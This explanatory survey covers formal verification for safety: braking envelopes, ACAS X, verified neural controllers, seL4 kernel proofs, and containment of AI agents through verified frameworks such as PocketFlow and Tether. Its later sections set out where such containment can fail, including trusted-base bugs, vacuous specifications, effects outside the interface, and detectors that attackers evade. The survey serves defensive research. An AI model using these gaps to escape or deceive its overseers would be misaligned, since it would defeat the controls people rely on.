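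A formula can also be trivially true. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) mentions that some programs have no runs, and any claim about all the runs of such a program is true. If every action had a test and all the tests failed, the controller would count as safe because the model stopped there, although a real car would keep rolling. Kabra and colleagues therefore require a proof that at least one action is always available. In the car model, braking is always available because it has no test.

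### Deriving the braking condition

A car that brakes at rate $b$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops. This suggests the invariant

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

which implies $d \ge 0$. Braking preserves it. The distance $d$ shrinks at rate $v$, and so does the braking distance, because its derivative is $2v \cdot (-b)/(2b) = -v$. The difference between the two stays constant until the car stops.

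Acceleration uses up some of that difference. If the car accelerates for the full $\varepsilon$ seconds, it travels $\varepsilon v + A\varepsilon^2/2$ and reaches the speed $v + A\varepsilon$. For the invariant to hold afterwards, we need

$$d - \left(\varepsilon v + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}\right) \ge \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}.$$

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives the condition $G$:

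$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon v\right) \le d.$$

The left side grows with $\varepsilon$, so if $G$ holds for the full interval, the invariant also holds at every earlier moment. Init requires that $A$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive, the speed is nonnegative, and the invariant holds. Induction over control cycles, as used for the gated counter, then proves that the car never passes the obstacle.

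At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $b = 5$ m/s², $A = 2$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ s, the condition requires $40 + 1.4 \times 2.01$, or about 42.8 metres. At this distance, the car can accelerate for a tenth of a second, reach 20.2 m/s with 40.8 metres left, and then brake to a stop at the obstacle. If it is any closer, it has to brake at once.

### What real arithmetic contributes

Once the prover has replaced the differential equations with their solutions, it must check statements such as this: for all values of $d$, $v$, $A$, $b$, $\varepsilon$ and $t$, if $G$ holds and $0 \le t \le \varepsilon$, then the invariant holds after $t$ seconds of acceleration. Such statements involve only addition, multiplication, comparisons and "for all" over the real numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement of this kind, although no algorithm can do the same for whole numbers.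 A computer can therefore check the step for infinitely many states and every choice of parameters.

However, the algorithm does not find the invariant. No algorithm can decide every dL formula, because the loops in these programs can simulate any computer program. Some motions also have no solution that real arithmetic can express. For these, the prover must use a condition it can verify from the derivatives alone, as in the braking argument above.

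Tarski's method works by quantifier elimination, which turns a statement into an equivalent one without "for all" or "there exists". Kabra and colleagues note that its computational complexity is doubly exponential, which limits the size of the problems they can solve. Simplifying formulas between steps can make it much faster. One of their benchmarks took 26 seconds with simplification and had not finished after 20 minutes without it.

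### Finding the conditions automatically

CESAR, which Kabra and colleagues built, automates the derivation. The engineer supplies the actions, the physics and the safety requirement, and leaves the invariant and the tests blank. As with the water tank, the ideal invariant contains every state from which some strategy keeps the system safe forever. A controller cannot solve a game each time it makes a decision, so CESAR looks for an explicit formula.

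The tool first finds the states from which repeating one action for ever keeps the system safe. For a train, this action is braking, and the tool produces the invariant and test derived above, with strict inequalities. If one action is not enough, it considers strategies that switch actions once, twice or more. In one benchmark, a robot moving left along a corridor has to turn down a side passage of width $2R$. It travels at speed $V$ and may have to wait $T$ seconds between decisions. If $VT$ exceeds $2R$, the robot could pass the whole opening before it can turn, so the tool includes the first stretch of corridor in the invariant only if $VT < 2R$.

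CESAR solved eight benchmarks in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X confirmed each solution in 8 to 44 seconds. Six of the solutions were optimal, meaning that no other solution covers more starting states or, for the same states, allows more actions. An optimal solution corresponds to a maximally permissive shield, which is possible here because the model contains no probabilities. For the other two benchmarks, where the equations of motion cannot be solved in a usable form, the envelopes are safe but may be too strict.

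### Checking a policy while it acts

The proof applies to a real car only if the car's policy stays within the envelope. The simplest way to ensure this is a shield that tests each proposed action and brakes if the action fails. Nathan Fulton and Platzer used this method in justified speculative control, which lets an agent learn freely among the verified actions as long as the world behaves like the model. If the world stops matching the model, the agent tries to return to a situation that the model covers.

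*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies a weakness of this and similar methods. The agents learn only from quantities a person has defined, such as speed and distance. If a car relies on a camera, the software that extracts these quantities from the images becomes part of the trusted base.

### Comparing an aircraft system with its envelope

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent mid-air collisions. It gives pilots vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", based on a table of scores computed from an MDP. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used KeYmaera X to prove when each piece of advice is safe. They could not verify the table directly because its scores vary across more than 29 million regions.

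For each type of advice, they derived a condition on the positions and velocities of the two aircraft. If the condition holds and the pilot follows the advice, the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. The pilot may react after a delay and choose any acceleration that meets a required minimum. The theorem therefore covers every pilot who complies and every system that gives advice only when the condition holds.

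Jeannin and colleagues then checked the table against these conditions at 648 billion combinations of values, which took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They first considered the roughly 196 billion cases with no earlier advice in force. In about 15 billion of these, the table gave advice that failed its condition although other advice would have passed.

Many of these cases were harmless because ACAS X could correct the advice later. The researchers therefore proved that a second, weaker condition is also sufficient for safety. It requires only that some follow-up advice can still prevent a collision. Under this condition, the number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Not all of these are dangerous, because a case can be safe without meeting the condition. In another 11 to 14 billion cases, no available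 advice satisfied the condition.

Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant velocity and that ACAS X has the exact positions of both aircraft. They also checked only the values stored in the table, while the real system interpolates between them. They therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later treated the encounter as a game, so that the other aircraft can make decisions too.

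### Proving that a network stays inside

Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace the ACAS X table. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method for checking such a network before deployment. A tool searches for an input that satisfies the envelope's invariant but leads the network to choose a forbidden action. If no such input exists, the envelope's guarantee applies to the network for unlimited time. The tool does not need to simulate the vehicle, because the envelope's proof covers the physics.

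The search is decidable for networks built from piecewise polynomial functions, including the common ReLU networks, because it is a question in real arithmetic. But standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and the braking condition contains $v^2$. The group's second method, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight lines, runs a standard verifier, and then checks exactly whether any apparent violations are real.

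The researchers applied this to collision avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. They assumed the other aircraft was in level flight and checked eight cases that differed in the previous advice. Two cases passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one example, the network's advice changed from climbing to descending, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, they found violations even in the two cases that had passed.

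They also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It did very well in tests, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space. The tests had missed this because they rarely included the wind patterns that caused trouble.

The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units, far fewer than a language model has. Checking actions at run time, instead of verifying the network, works for a policy of any size.

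### Learning the strength of the brakes

A fixed envelope has to assume the worst about anything that engineers do not know. Feng and colleagues let the envelope become more permissive as measurements arrive. In one of their models, a train that receives the command $u$ actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The safety proof uses a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$, which guarantee a braking rate of at least

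$$\underline{\theta}\, b - \bar{\varphi}.$$

If $b = 5$ and the only known bounds are $\theta \ge 0.8$ and $\varphi \le 0.5$, the train is guaranteed to brake at 3.5 m/s² or more and must allow 57 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements later show that $\theta \ge 0.95$ and $\varphi \le 0.1$, the guaranteed rate rises to 4.65 m/s² and the distance falls to 43 metres. The engineers do not need a new proof, because the original one covers all values of the bounds.

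Measurements contain noise, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong. Each statistical update uses up part of the agent's total risk budget. The agent may choose which measurements to combine, but only before it sees their values. Otherwise it could pick measurements whose errors happened to favour a looser limit. Feng and colleagues prove that every agent behind this shield remains safe with probability at least one minus the budget. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing and the guarantee still holds.

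They tested the method on trains, a robot looking for a bridge in the dark, and a simplified version of ACAS X. The budget was 0.001 in total for the hill task and one in ten million per episode for the others.

| Task | Crashes during training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, irregular tracks and precise sensors | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
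| Train, regular tracks and noisy sensors | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The numbers are averages over several runs. No agent with either kind of shield crashed during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed one, and it added at most 15% to the computing time during training. The river task was impossible with the fixed shield, because the robot could not use what it learned about the bridge's position.

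The method still relies on the form of the model. In the first train example, the brakes must follow a linear rule and the sensor noise must have the assumed distribution.

### When the car does not match the model

All of these proofs can fail in practice if a number in the model is wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the car from the braking example can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5. The envelope still lets it accelerate when it is 42.8 metres from the obstacle. After reaching 20.2 m/s, it needs 51 metres to stop but has only 40.8, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. A slow computer can also cause a crash. If the car accelerates for 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 before its next decision, it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s, even if it can brake at the full 5 m/s².

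Every model deviates from the real world, so *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) generates a monitor from the verified model to check at run time whether the system's behaviour is consistent with that model. On the wet road, a tenth of a second of braking would reduce the speed by 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5, and a monitor with accurate sensors would detect the difference. But the car would already be too close to stop in time. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a value of $b$ that the brakes achieve even in bad conditions, though the car will then drive more cautiously.

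The monitor introduces another gap. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* explains that the monitor's formulas involve real numbers, which computers cannot always represent exactly. If a program rounded the required 42.814 metres down to 42.8, it would let the car accelerate when it was slightly too close to the obstacle, so the program must always round in the direction that favours braking.

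### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this way of working to AI in general. The approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification within the model. In the car example, these are the equations of motion, the requirement $d \ge 0$ and KeYmaera X. The paper argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach.

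Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build good enough models for the threats that matter most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require predicting its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

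The specification can be as hard to get right as the model. The condition $d \ge 0$ is easy to write down, but Dickson points out that misinformation is hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour through software, data and rules face fundamental as well as practical limits.

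Dickson also asks how a user could know that a machine is the one described in its proof. The proof would not reveal a backdoor or a manufacturing fault, so it would need to come with continuous physical inspections. Likewise, a certificate for the car's controller does not guarantee safety if a mechanic has fitted weaker brakes.

Defenders of the approach reply that they do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones with verification in mind. Bridge engineers, for example, follow tested design rules, and a computer could prove that a new design complies with them. The proof would rule out mistakes in applying the rules, but it would not establish the rules themselves, which rest on measurements and long experience.

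Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson also criticises, expect AI to help overcome the remaining obstacles. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration in which his group trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically extracted the algorithm it had learned as a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. This addresses the difficulty of understanding a network, but addition needs no model of the physical world. Dickson agrees that AI is likely to help with proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with modelling and specification.

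Another reply is that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the advocates make. A reader of the post points out that one proposal was for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a much narrower goal than proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless. Dickson also portrays the advocates as promising zero failure rates, but the DNA proposal discussed in the post asks only that the risk stay below a conservative bound.

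The modelling problem is therefore more serious for some properties than for others. The braking proof needs a few quantities that engineers can measure, and they can choose cautious values for each. Proving that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a forbidden list requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. The synthesiser would still produce a dangerous sequence that was missing from the list.

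## A kernel and an agent framework proved safe for whatever they run

An AI agent on a computer acts only through software, which engineers can inspect line by line. Proving properties of that software requires a model of the processor, but not of roads, weather or the human body. The operating-system kernel seL4 has had such a proof since 2009, and similar methods now exist for the frameworks that run AI agents.

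A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and devices for all other programs. A program on the seL4 kernel can run ordinary instructions, but the processor's memory hardware confines it to the pages the kernel has assigned. For anything else, such as sending a message, it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel. Most requests need a capability, an unforgeable token in protected memory that names an object and the program's rights over it.

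In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues assume that all programs running after start-up are malicious, work together, know the kernel's code, and may run any instructions and attempt any system call. This is a havoc model, like the one for the gated counter, so the proofs also cover any AI that runs as an ordinary program.

### The integrity theorem

In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved that no program running on seL4 can change anything it has no authority over. A running system may contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so they summarise the intended rights in a graph $G$, whose nodes are the system's components and whose edges are rights such as Read, Write and Send.

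Write $\text{fits}(G,s)$ if $G$ is well formed and every right that exists in state $s$ also appears in $G$. Write $\text{allowed}(G,s,s')$ if $G$ permits the running component to make every change between $s$ and $s'$. For example, a component may change itself in any way, and may deliver a message to a waiting receiver if it has the right to send there. In simplified form, the theorem covers any system call that takes the system from $s$ to $s'$:

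$$\text{fits}(G,s) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{allowed}(G,s,s') \,\wedge\, \text{fits}(G,s').$$

The claim about $\text{allowed}$ is integrity. The claim about $\text{fits}(G,s')$ is authority confinement, which means that programs cannot acquire rights beyond those in $G$. It makes $\text{fits}$ an invariant, so the theorem applies again at the next call. The changes also add up correctly:

$$\text{allowed}(G,s_0,s_1) \wedge \text{allowed}(G,s_1,s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{allowed}(G,s_0,s_2).$$

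By induction, the limits hold over any number of calls.

Sewell and colleagues use the example of a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different secrecy levels. The router inside it is a complete Linux system, with far too much code to verify. The theorem limits what the router can change, based only on the router's rights, and would do the same for an AI agent in its place.

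The theorem does not cover every component. A well-formed graph cannot give the running component complete control over another component, because the first could then make the second act on its behalf. The device also contains a small manager program, which starts a new router at each switch and has access to both networks. The graph is not well formed for the manager, so engineers have to verify the manager's code.

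### From the specification to the C code

Sewell and colleagues proved integrity for an abstract specification of the kernel rather than directly for its C code. Earlier work had proved that the code refines this specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the code can do. It therefore over-approximates the code, so integrity also holds for the code.

That earlier proof took about 25 person-years. The integrity proof built on it and needed 10,500 lines and about 10 person-months. It revealed no violations in the kernel, although earlier proof work had found a few in the specification. Those involved rights that made little sense, such as read-only access to a thread, and the developers removed them.

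### Why confidentiality compares two runs

Integrity limits what a program can change, but a program might still learn a secret without changing anything it shouldn't. The confidentiality theorem compares two runs because a single run cannot show whether this has happened. If a program outputs 7, it has leaked something only if a different secret would have led to a different output.

Murray and colleagues divide the programs into partitions, which take turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule. They prove that if two states of the system differ only in information that may not reach partition $p$, then $p$ looks exactly the same after any number of steps from each state. The proof is again an induction over steps, but its invariant is a relation between two states, namely that they look the same to $p$.

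Refinement needs more care with confidentiality, because an implementation can comply with its specification and still leak a secret. For example, if a specification allows a call to return either 0 or 1, an implementation that always returns a secret bit complies in every run. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every such open choice that a program could observe, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The security proof itself took another 26 and, at 27,756 lines, is more than twice as long as the integrity proof.

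### What the kernel proofs assume

Murray and colleagues assume without proof that the hardware, the compiler, the boot code and 450 lines of assembly are correct, that the system starts with the intended rights, and that devices do not write directly to memory. For confidentiality, programs must also check devices for new data instead of receiving interrupts, and communication channels between partitions must be permanent. The theorem does not cover timing, so a program might still infer something from how long an operation takes.

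Later work removed the compiler from this list on some processors. The compiler is a concern because it is much larger than the kernel, probably contains bugs, and may interpret ambiguous C code differently from the proof (Heiser, 2026). According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, an automatic tool now verifies the compiled machine code, as long as the compiler uses moderate optimisation.

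The proofs also have to be extended to new processors. In August 2026, the verification company Proofcraft (2026) announced that it had proved confidentiality for 64-bit Arm, having already proved integrity. Barry (2026) explains that this required new techniques, because data from virtual processors and floating-point units can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches between programs. In June, Proofcraft had announced that it had verified a version of the kernel with extra real-time features for RISC-V processors. For 64-bit Intel-type processors, seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof that the code matches its specification, but no security proofs.

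The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proofs. Over the same period, small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Problems are therefore more likely in the trusted base than in the verified code.

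### An agent framework with an unconstrained AI

seL4 can keep an agent away from another program's memory, but it has no concept of a tool call or an approved list of tools. Those belong to the agent framework, the software that reads a language model's requests and carries them out. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verified a very small framework called PocketFlow. They compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity if active control fails.

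A PocketFlow workflow is a graph of processing steps, and a central loop moves from one step to the next according to the chosen action. Moon and Varshney verified a version of this loop in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and then compiled it to Python. The Dafny program again uses a havoc model, representing the AI as a method with no body. The method's declaration gives only a return type, `Action`, so the verifier must consider every value of that type at every call.

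Mathematically, the framework is a labelled transition system

$$\mathcal{T} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{E}, s^0, \rightarrow),$$

with states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$ that the AI may return, boundary events $\mathcal{E}$ and an initial state $s^0$. A boundary event is an effect on the outside world, such as reading a file, or a special event for "no effect". The notation $s \xrightarrow[a]{e} s'$ means that action $a$ in state $s$ can produce event $e$ and lead to state $s'$. Every state must have at least one possible step for every action, for the same reason as in the car model.

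The safety requirement is a condition $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ on each step. If the AI asks for a forbidden file, for example, the framework can satisfy $\Pi$ by producing the "no effect" event.

### The three refinement conditions

As with seL4, the proof uses a simple abstract model $M$ and a more detailed implementation $I$. The relation $\mathcal{R}$ records which of their states correspond, and $\mathcal{Q}$ does the same for their events. $I$ refines $M$ if three conditions hold:

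- **Initial states (R1):** the initial states correspond, so $(s_M^0, s_I^0) \in \mathcal{R}$.
- **Steps (R2):** if $(s_M, s_I) \in \mathcal{R}$ and the implementation can take a step $s_I \xrightarrow[a]{e_I} s_I'$, the model can take a step $s_M \xrightarrow[a]{e_M} s_M'$ with the same action, such that $(s_M', s_I') \in \mathcal{R}$ and $(e_M, e_I) \in \mathcal{Q}$.
- **Safety (R3):** for every such pair of steps, $\Pi_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M')$ implies $\Pi_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I')$.

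The soundness theorem states that if $I$ refines $M$, and $M$ satisfies $\Pi_M$ at every step for every sequence of actions, then $I$ satisfies $\Pi_I$ at every step, whichever AI chooses the actions.

To prove this, take any AI and any run of the implementation with that AI. The initial states correspond by R1. If the states correspond after $i$ steps, then by R2 the model can take a step with the same action, and the resulting states also correspond. By induction, this gives a complete run of the model with exactly the AI's actions. The model is safe for every sequence of actions, so $\Pi_M$ holds at each step of this run. By R3, $\Pi_I$ then holds at each step of the implementation's run.

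PocketFlow's `Action` type has four variants. The rules let the agent read files only in a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and continue for at most a fixed number of steps. The theorem therefore means, for example, that no AI acting only through the verified loop can make it read a file outside the workspace.

### A specification that passes because a list is empty

Moon and Varshney used language models to write most of the specifications and proofs, and Dafny to check them. A model that can see a program's code may write a safety requirement that just describes what the code already does, so they added an information barrier, which hides the code from the model while it writes the requirement.

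They tested the method on two workflows, each with and without the barrier, for four runs in total. One workflow reads files, and the other looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens because the model also had to read the code.

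Before the final check, each specification had to pass three tests. The Dafny code had to be well formed, and the proof had to fail both when the pipeline removed most of the invariant and when a language model inserted a plausible mistake. The last two tests are meant to catch specifications that would accept anything.

One faulty specification passed all three. The document workflow keeps a list called `docs_read`, and every document on it should come from an approved set. The researchers' template had no such list, but it did have one for tool calls, with the requirement

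$$\text{every entry of } \texttt{tool\_calls} \text{ is in } \texttt{allowed\_tools}.$$

With the barrier in place, the language model used `tool_calls` to stand for the documents, so the proof restricted which documents the workflow could read. Without the barrier, the model had access to the code, which showed that the workflow made no tool calls, so it left the list empty in every state. The requirement was then true only because there were no entries to check, and the proof did not restrict which documents the workflow could read.

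This is a vacuous specification, meaning it is true for a reason unrelated to safety. The tests missed it because they checked the main invariant but not whether each requirement could ever apply. Moon and Varshney propose also testing whether each restricted list can become non-empty. That test would have caught this case, but it would not catch a list that contains the wrong things.

Such mistakes matter more as proofs become easier to produce. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of checked proof for the encryption library behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. No proof checker can determine whether those lines express what people intended, so people still have to review them. The seL4 project likewise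 tests its verified code, partly to check whether the specification matches what the developers wanted.

### Effects outside the interface

The theorem about PocketFlow protects the outside world only if every effect the agent can cause passes through the verified loop and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity. Python programs can normally open files and network connections directly, so someone has to make sure the agent cannot. The trusted base also includes the rules, the relations $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{Q}$, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that converts the language model's output into an `Action`. The proof does not cover the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework in a sandbox to limit the damage if any of these fail.

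They argue that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already covers every possible sequence of actions. It is less clear for the trusted base, since a more capable agent is more likely to find any mistake there.

They also claim that no method applied to the AI itself can provide a universal guarantee. The verified aircraft networks in the previous section are small-scale counterexamples, though nobody has such a proof for a large language model.

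The guarantee is also less informative when the interface defines actions broadly. If one action were "run this shell command", with any text as the command, the agent could use it to read files, delete them or contact a server, and the framework would record all of these as the same event. The proof would then establish little more than that the agent runs shell commands. Moon and Varshney therefore advise developers to offer a small set of narrowly defined actions.

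Even a narrow interface does not ensure truthfulness, because an agent that reads only approved files can still misreport their contents. The verified rules refer to actions, their arguments, events and the state of the system, so they cannot express whether a statement is true or misleading.

### Proofs about shell commands

Many coding agents need a shell, and *Tether* can enforce useful rules on agents that have one. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the command's system calls. It then translates these calls into a sequence of abstract actions of eleven kinds, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the rules permit every action, Tether makes the command's changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them.

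The proofs concern the abstract actions. A state $S$ contains the agent's privilege level, a security label for each file and network address, and a label for the agent's context, which is the information it has seen. If $\delta(S,a)$ is the normal effect of action $a$, the monitored effect is

$$\hat{\delta}(S,a) = \begin{cases} \delta(S,a) & \text{if the rules allow } a \text{ in } S,\\ S & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

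This has the same form as the gated counter. The same command can be safe at one time and unsafe at another, depending on the labels. For instance, an agent may upload a public report, but if it copies a sensitive inventory into the report, the report's label becomes "Sensitive" and the rules block the upload.

Tether's developers proved seven invariants for their benchmark rules. One is that secret data never enter the agent's context. Part of the proof shows by induction that the context's label, on the scale Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, never reaches Secret if it starts lower. Reading a file raises the context's label to the file's label if that is higher, but the rules forbid reading a file labelled Secret. The same applies to receiving data from a network. No other action changes the context's label, and a forbidden action changes nothing. The full theorem also tracks the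 data themselves, to show that copying cannot separate a secret from its label.

The proof assumes that Tether translates system calls correctly. If the translation missed a copy, a file could end up with too low a label, and the rules would permit an upload they should block. The developers tested this part but did not prove it correct. They generated random chains of file operations, carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and compared the results with the expected ones. Tether over-approximates uncertain data flows, so if a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats data from the first as copied to the second, even if it was not.

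Tether's trusted base also includes the operating system, the tracing software, the network proxy, Lean's compiler and Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. A soundness bug in the kernel can let it accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel, and links to two analyses of soundness bugs from August 2026.

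In October, Lean added four more checkers. One comes with a proof that it is consistent, which Lean's official kernel has checked. That proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. Another is a translation of this checker into a different programming language. If a proof passes all of these checkers, a bug in any single one is unlikely to be the reason.

Tether checks one run at a time, so it cannot establish the kind of confidentiality in the seL4 theorem, which compares two runs. It tracks where data moves, but a program can also reveal a secret indirectly, by acting differently depending on what the secret is.

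### Rules that rely on imperfect detectors

Tether takes each file's initial label as given. In practice, a classifier may have to estimate whether a file contains personal data, and it will sometimes be wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) calculates how likely a violation could then be, without assuming that the errors are independent.

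In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The tool that removes sensitive data fails with probability 0.1. The combined file is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the tool fails. If these events were independent, the probability of a leak would be

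$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272.$$

But the tool might fail only when A is sensitive, and only when B is not. The probability is then

$$\min(0.9,\, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3,$$

which is the highest value that any correlation can produce. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 0.3 or more would stop the agent here, but it would let the file through if it assumed independence. The difference can be much larger. Running the same removal tool twice seems to reduce its failure rate from 0.1 to 0.01, but if it misses the same data both times, the rate is still 0.1.

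The exact worst case is the solution to a linear program with one variable for every combination of true and false facts. With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ variables, too many for long runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve a simpler problem that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Every real probability distribution satisfies its constraints, so its maximum is never below the true worst case. The calculation took an average of 0.2 seconds on one set of agent runs and 0.3 seconds on another.

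Over a long run, the bound may rise to 1 and become useless. Suppose an agent combines twenty files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive. If the chances were independent, the result would be sensitive with probability 0.64. In the worst case, exactly one of the twenty files is sensitive every time, though not always the same one, and the probability is 1. Information about how the errors are related can lower the bound, but engineers may not have it.

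The calculation also requires the correct error rate for each detector. Engineers estimate this rate by testing the detector on examples with known answers. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot affect how often the detectors fail. If an attacker can write text that a detector tends to miss, the measured error rate is too low, and the bound may be too low as well.

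## A swarm with any number of agents

Some accidents involve more than one agent. Two delivery robots may each follow their instructions and still meet in a corridor that has room for only one. If the owner can add robots at any time, a safety proof has to cover every possible number of them. An algorithm that checks one robot, then two, then three, and so on will never finish.

The parameterised verification problem is to settle the whole list at once. An engineer supplies a property $\varphi$ and a template, which describes a single agent. Write $T(n)$ for the system in which $n$ copies of the template run together. The task is to determine whether

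$$T(n) \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ for every } n.$$

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example of checking that two agents are never in a restricted area together, however many agents there are. A finite family of MDPs can be checked by splitting it into smaller parts, but the splitting would never end when the number of agents is unlimited.

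### A row of agents that acts as a computer

No algorithm solves this problem for every template, even if each agent has only finitely many states. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) credits this result to *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986).

*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a proof in which a row of agents imitates a Turing machine, with one agent for each cell of the tape. Each agent stores the symbol in its cell, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state. Agents move the head by sending messages to their left or right neighbours. If the machine accepts its input, it uses only a finite number $N$ of cells, so a row of $N$ agents reaches the accepting state. If the machine never accepts, no row of any length reaches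 that state. The property "no agent ever stores the accepting state" therefore holds for every $n$ exactly when the machine never accepts, and no algorithm can decide that for all machines.

Checking one swarm size after another can find any violation, but it can never confirm that every size is safe. Search has the same limit for Pérez-Acle's arbitrary programs.

The number $n$ can limit steps instead of counting agents. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) uses the halting problem to prove that checking the whole of one such family is undecidable, even though an algorithm can check each member.

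### A cutoff and its proof

For some classes of systems, there is a cutoff, a number $c$ such that correctness for systems of up to $c$ agents implies correctness for every size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that a cutoff exists for a class of systems with two kinds of action. A private action changes only the agent that performs it. A shared action happens only when all agents can perform it, and they all perform it together. If the property concerns $k$ agents at a time, $k$ is a cutoff. For example, $k$ is 2 for the property "no two agents are in the restricted area".

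To prove this for a safety property, suppose that some $k$ agents commit a violation in a system of $n$ agents. The agents are identical, so we can number these $k$ agents from 1 to $k$. If we delete the others, the remaining agents can still perform their private actions. They can also still perform every shared action, because deleting an agent only removes one that might have been unable to join in. The same violation therefore occurs in the system with $k$ agents, so if the system with $k$ agents is safe, every larger system is safe too.

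The check also gives no false alarms, because a violation by $k$ agents can occur in any larger system if every extra agent copies agent 1. Whenever agent 1 performs a private action, the extra agents perform it immediately afterwards, one at a time. They are then in the same state as agent 1 and can join any shared action that it can. Agents 1 to $k$ behave exactly as before, except that they pause while the extra agents copy each private action.

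Because of these pauses, the property is not allowed to refer to the next step. A property that did could reveal how many agents there are, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that allowing it makes the problem undecidable again.

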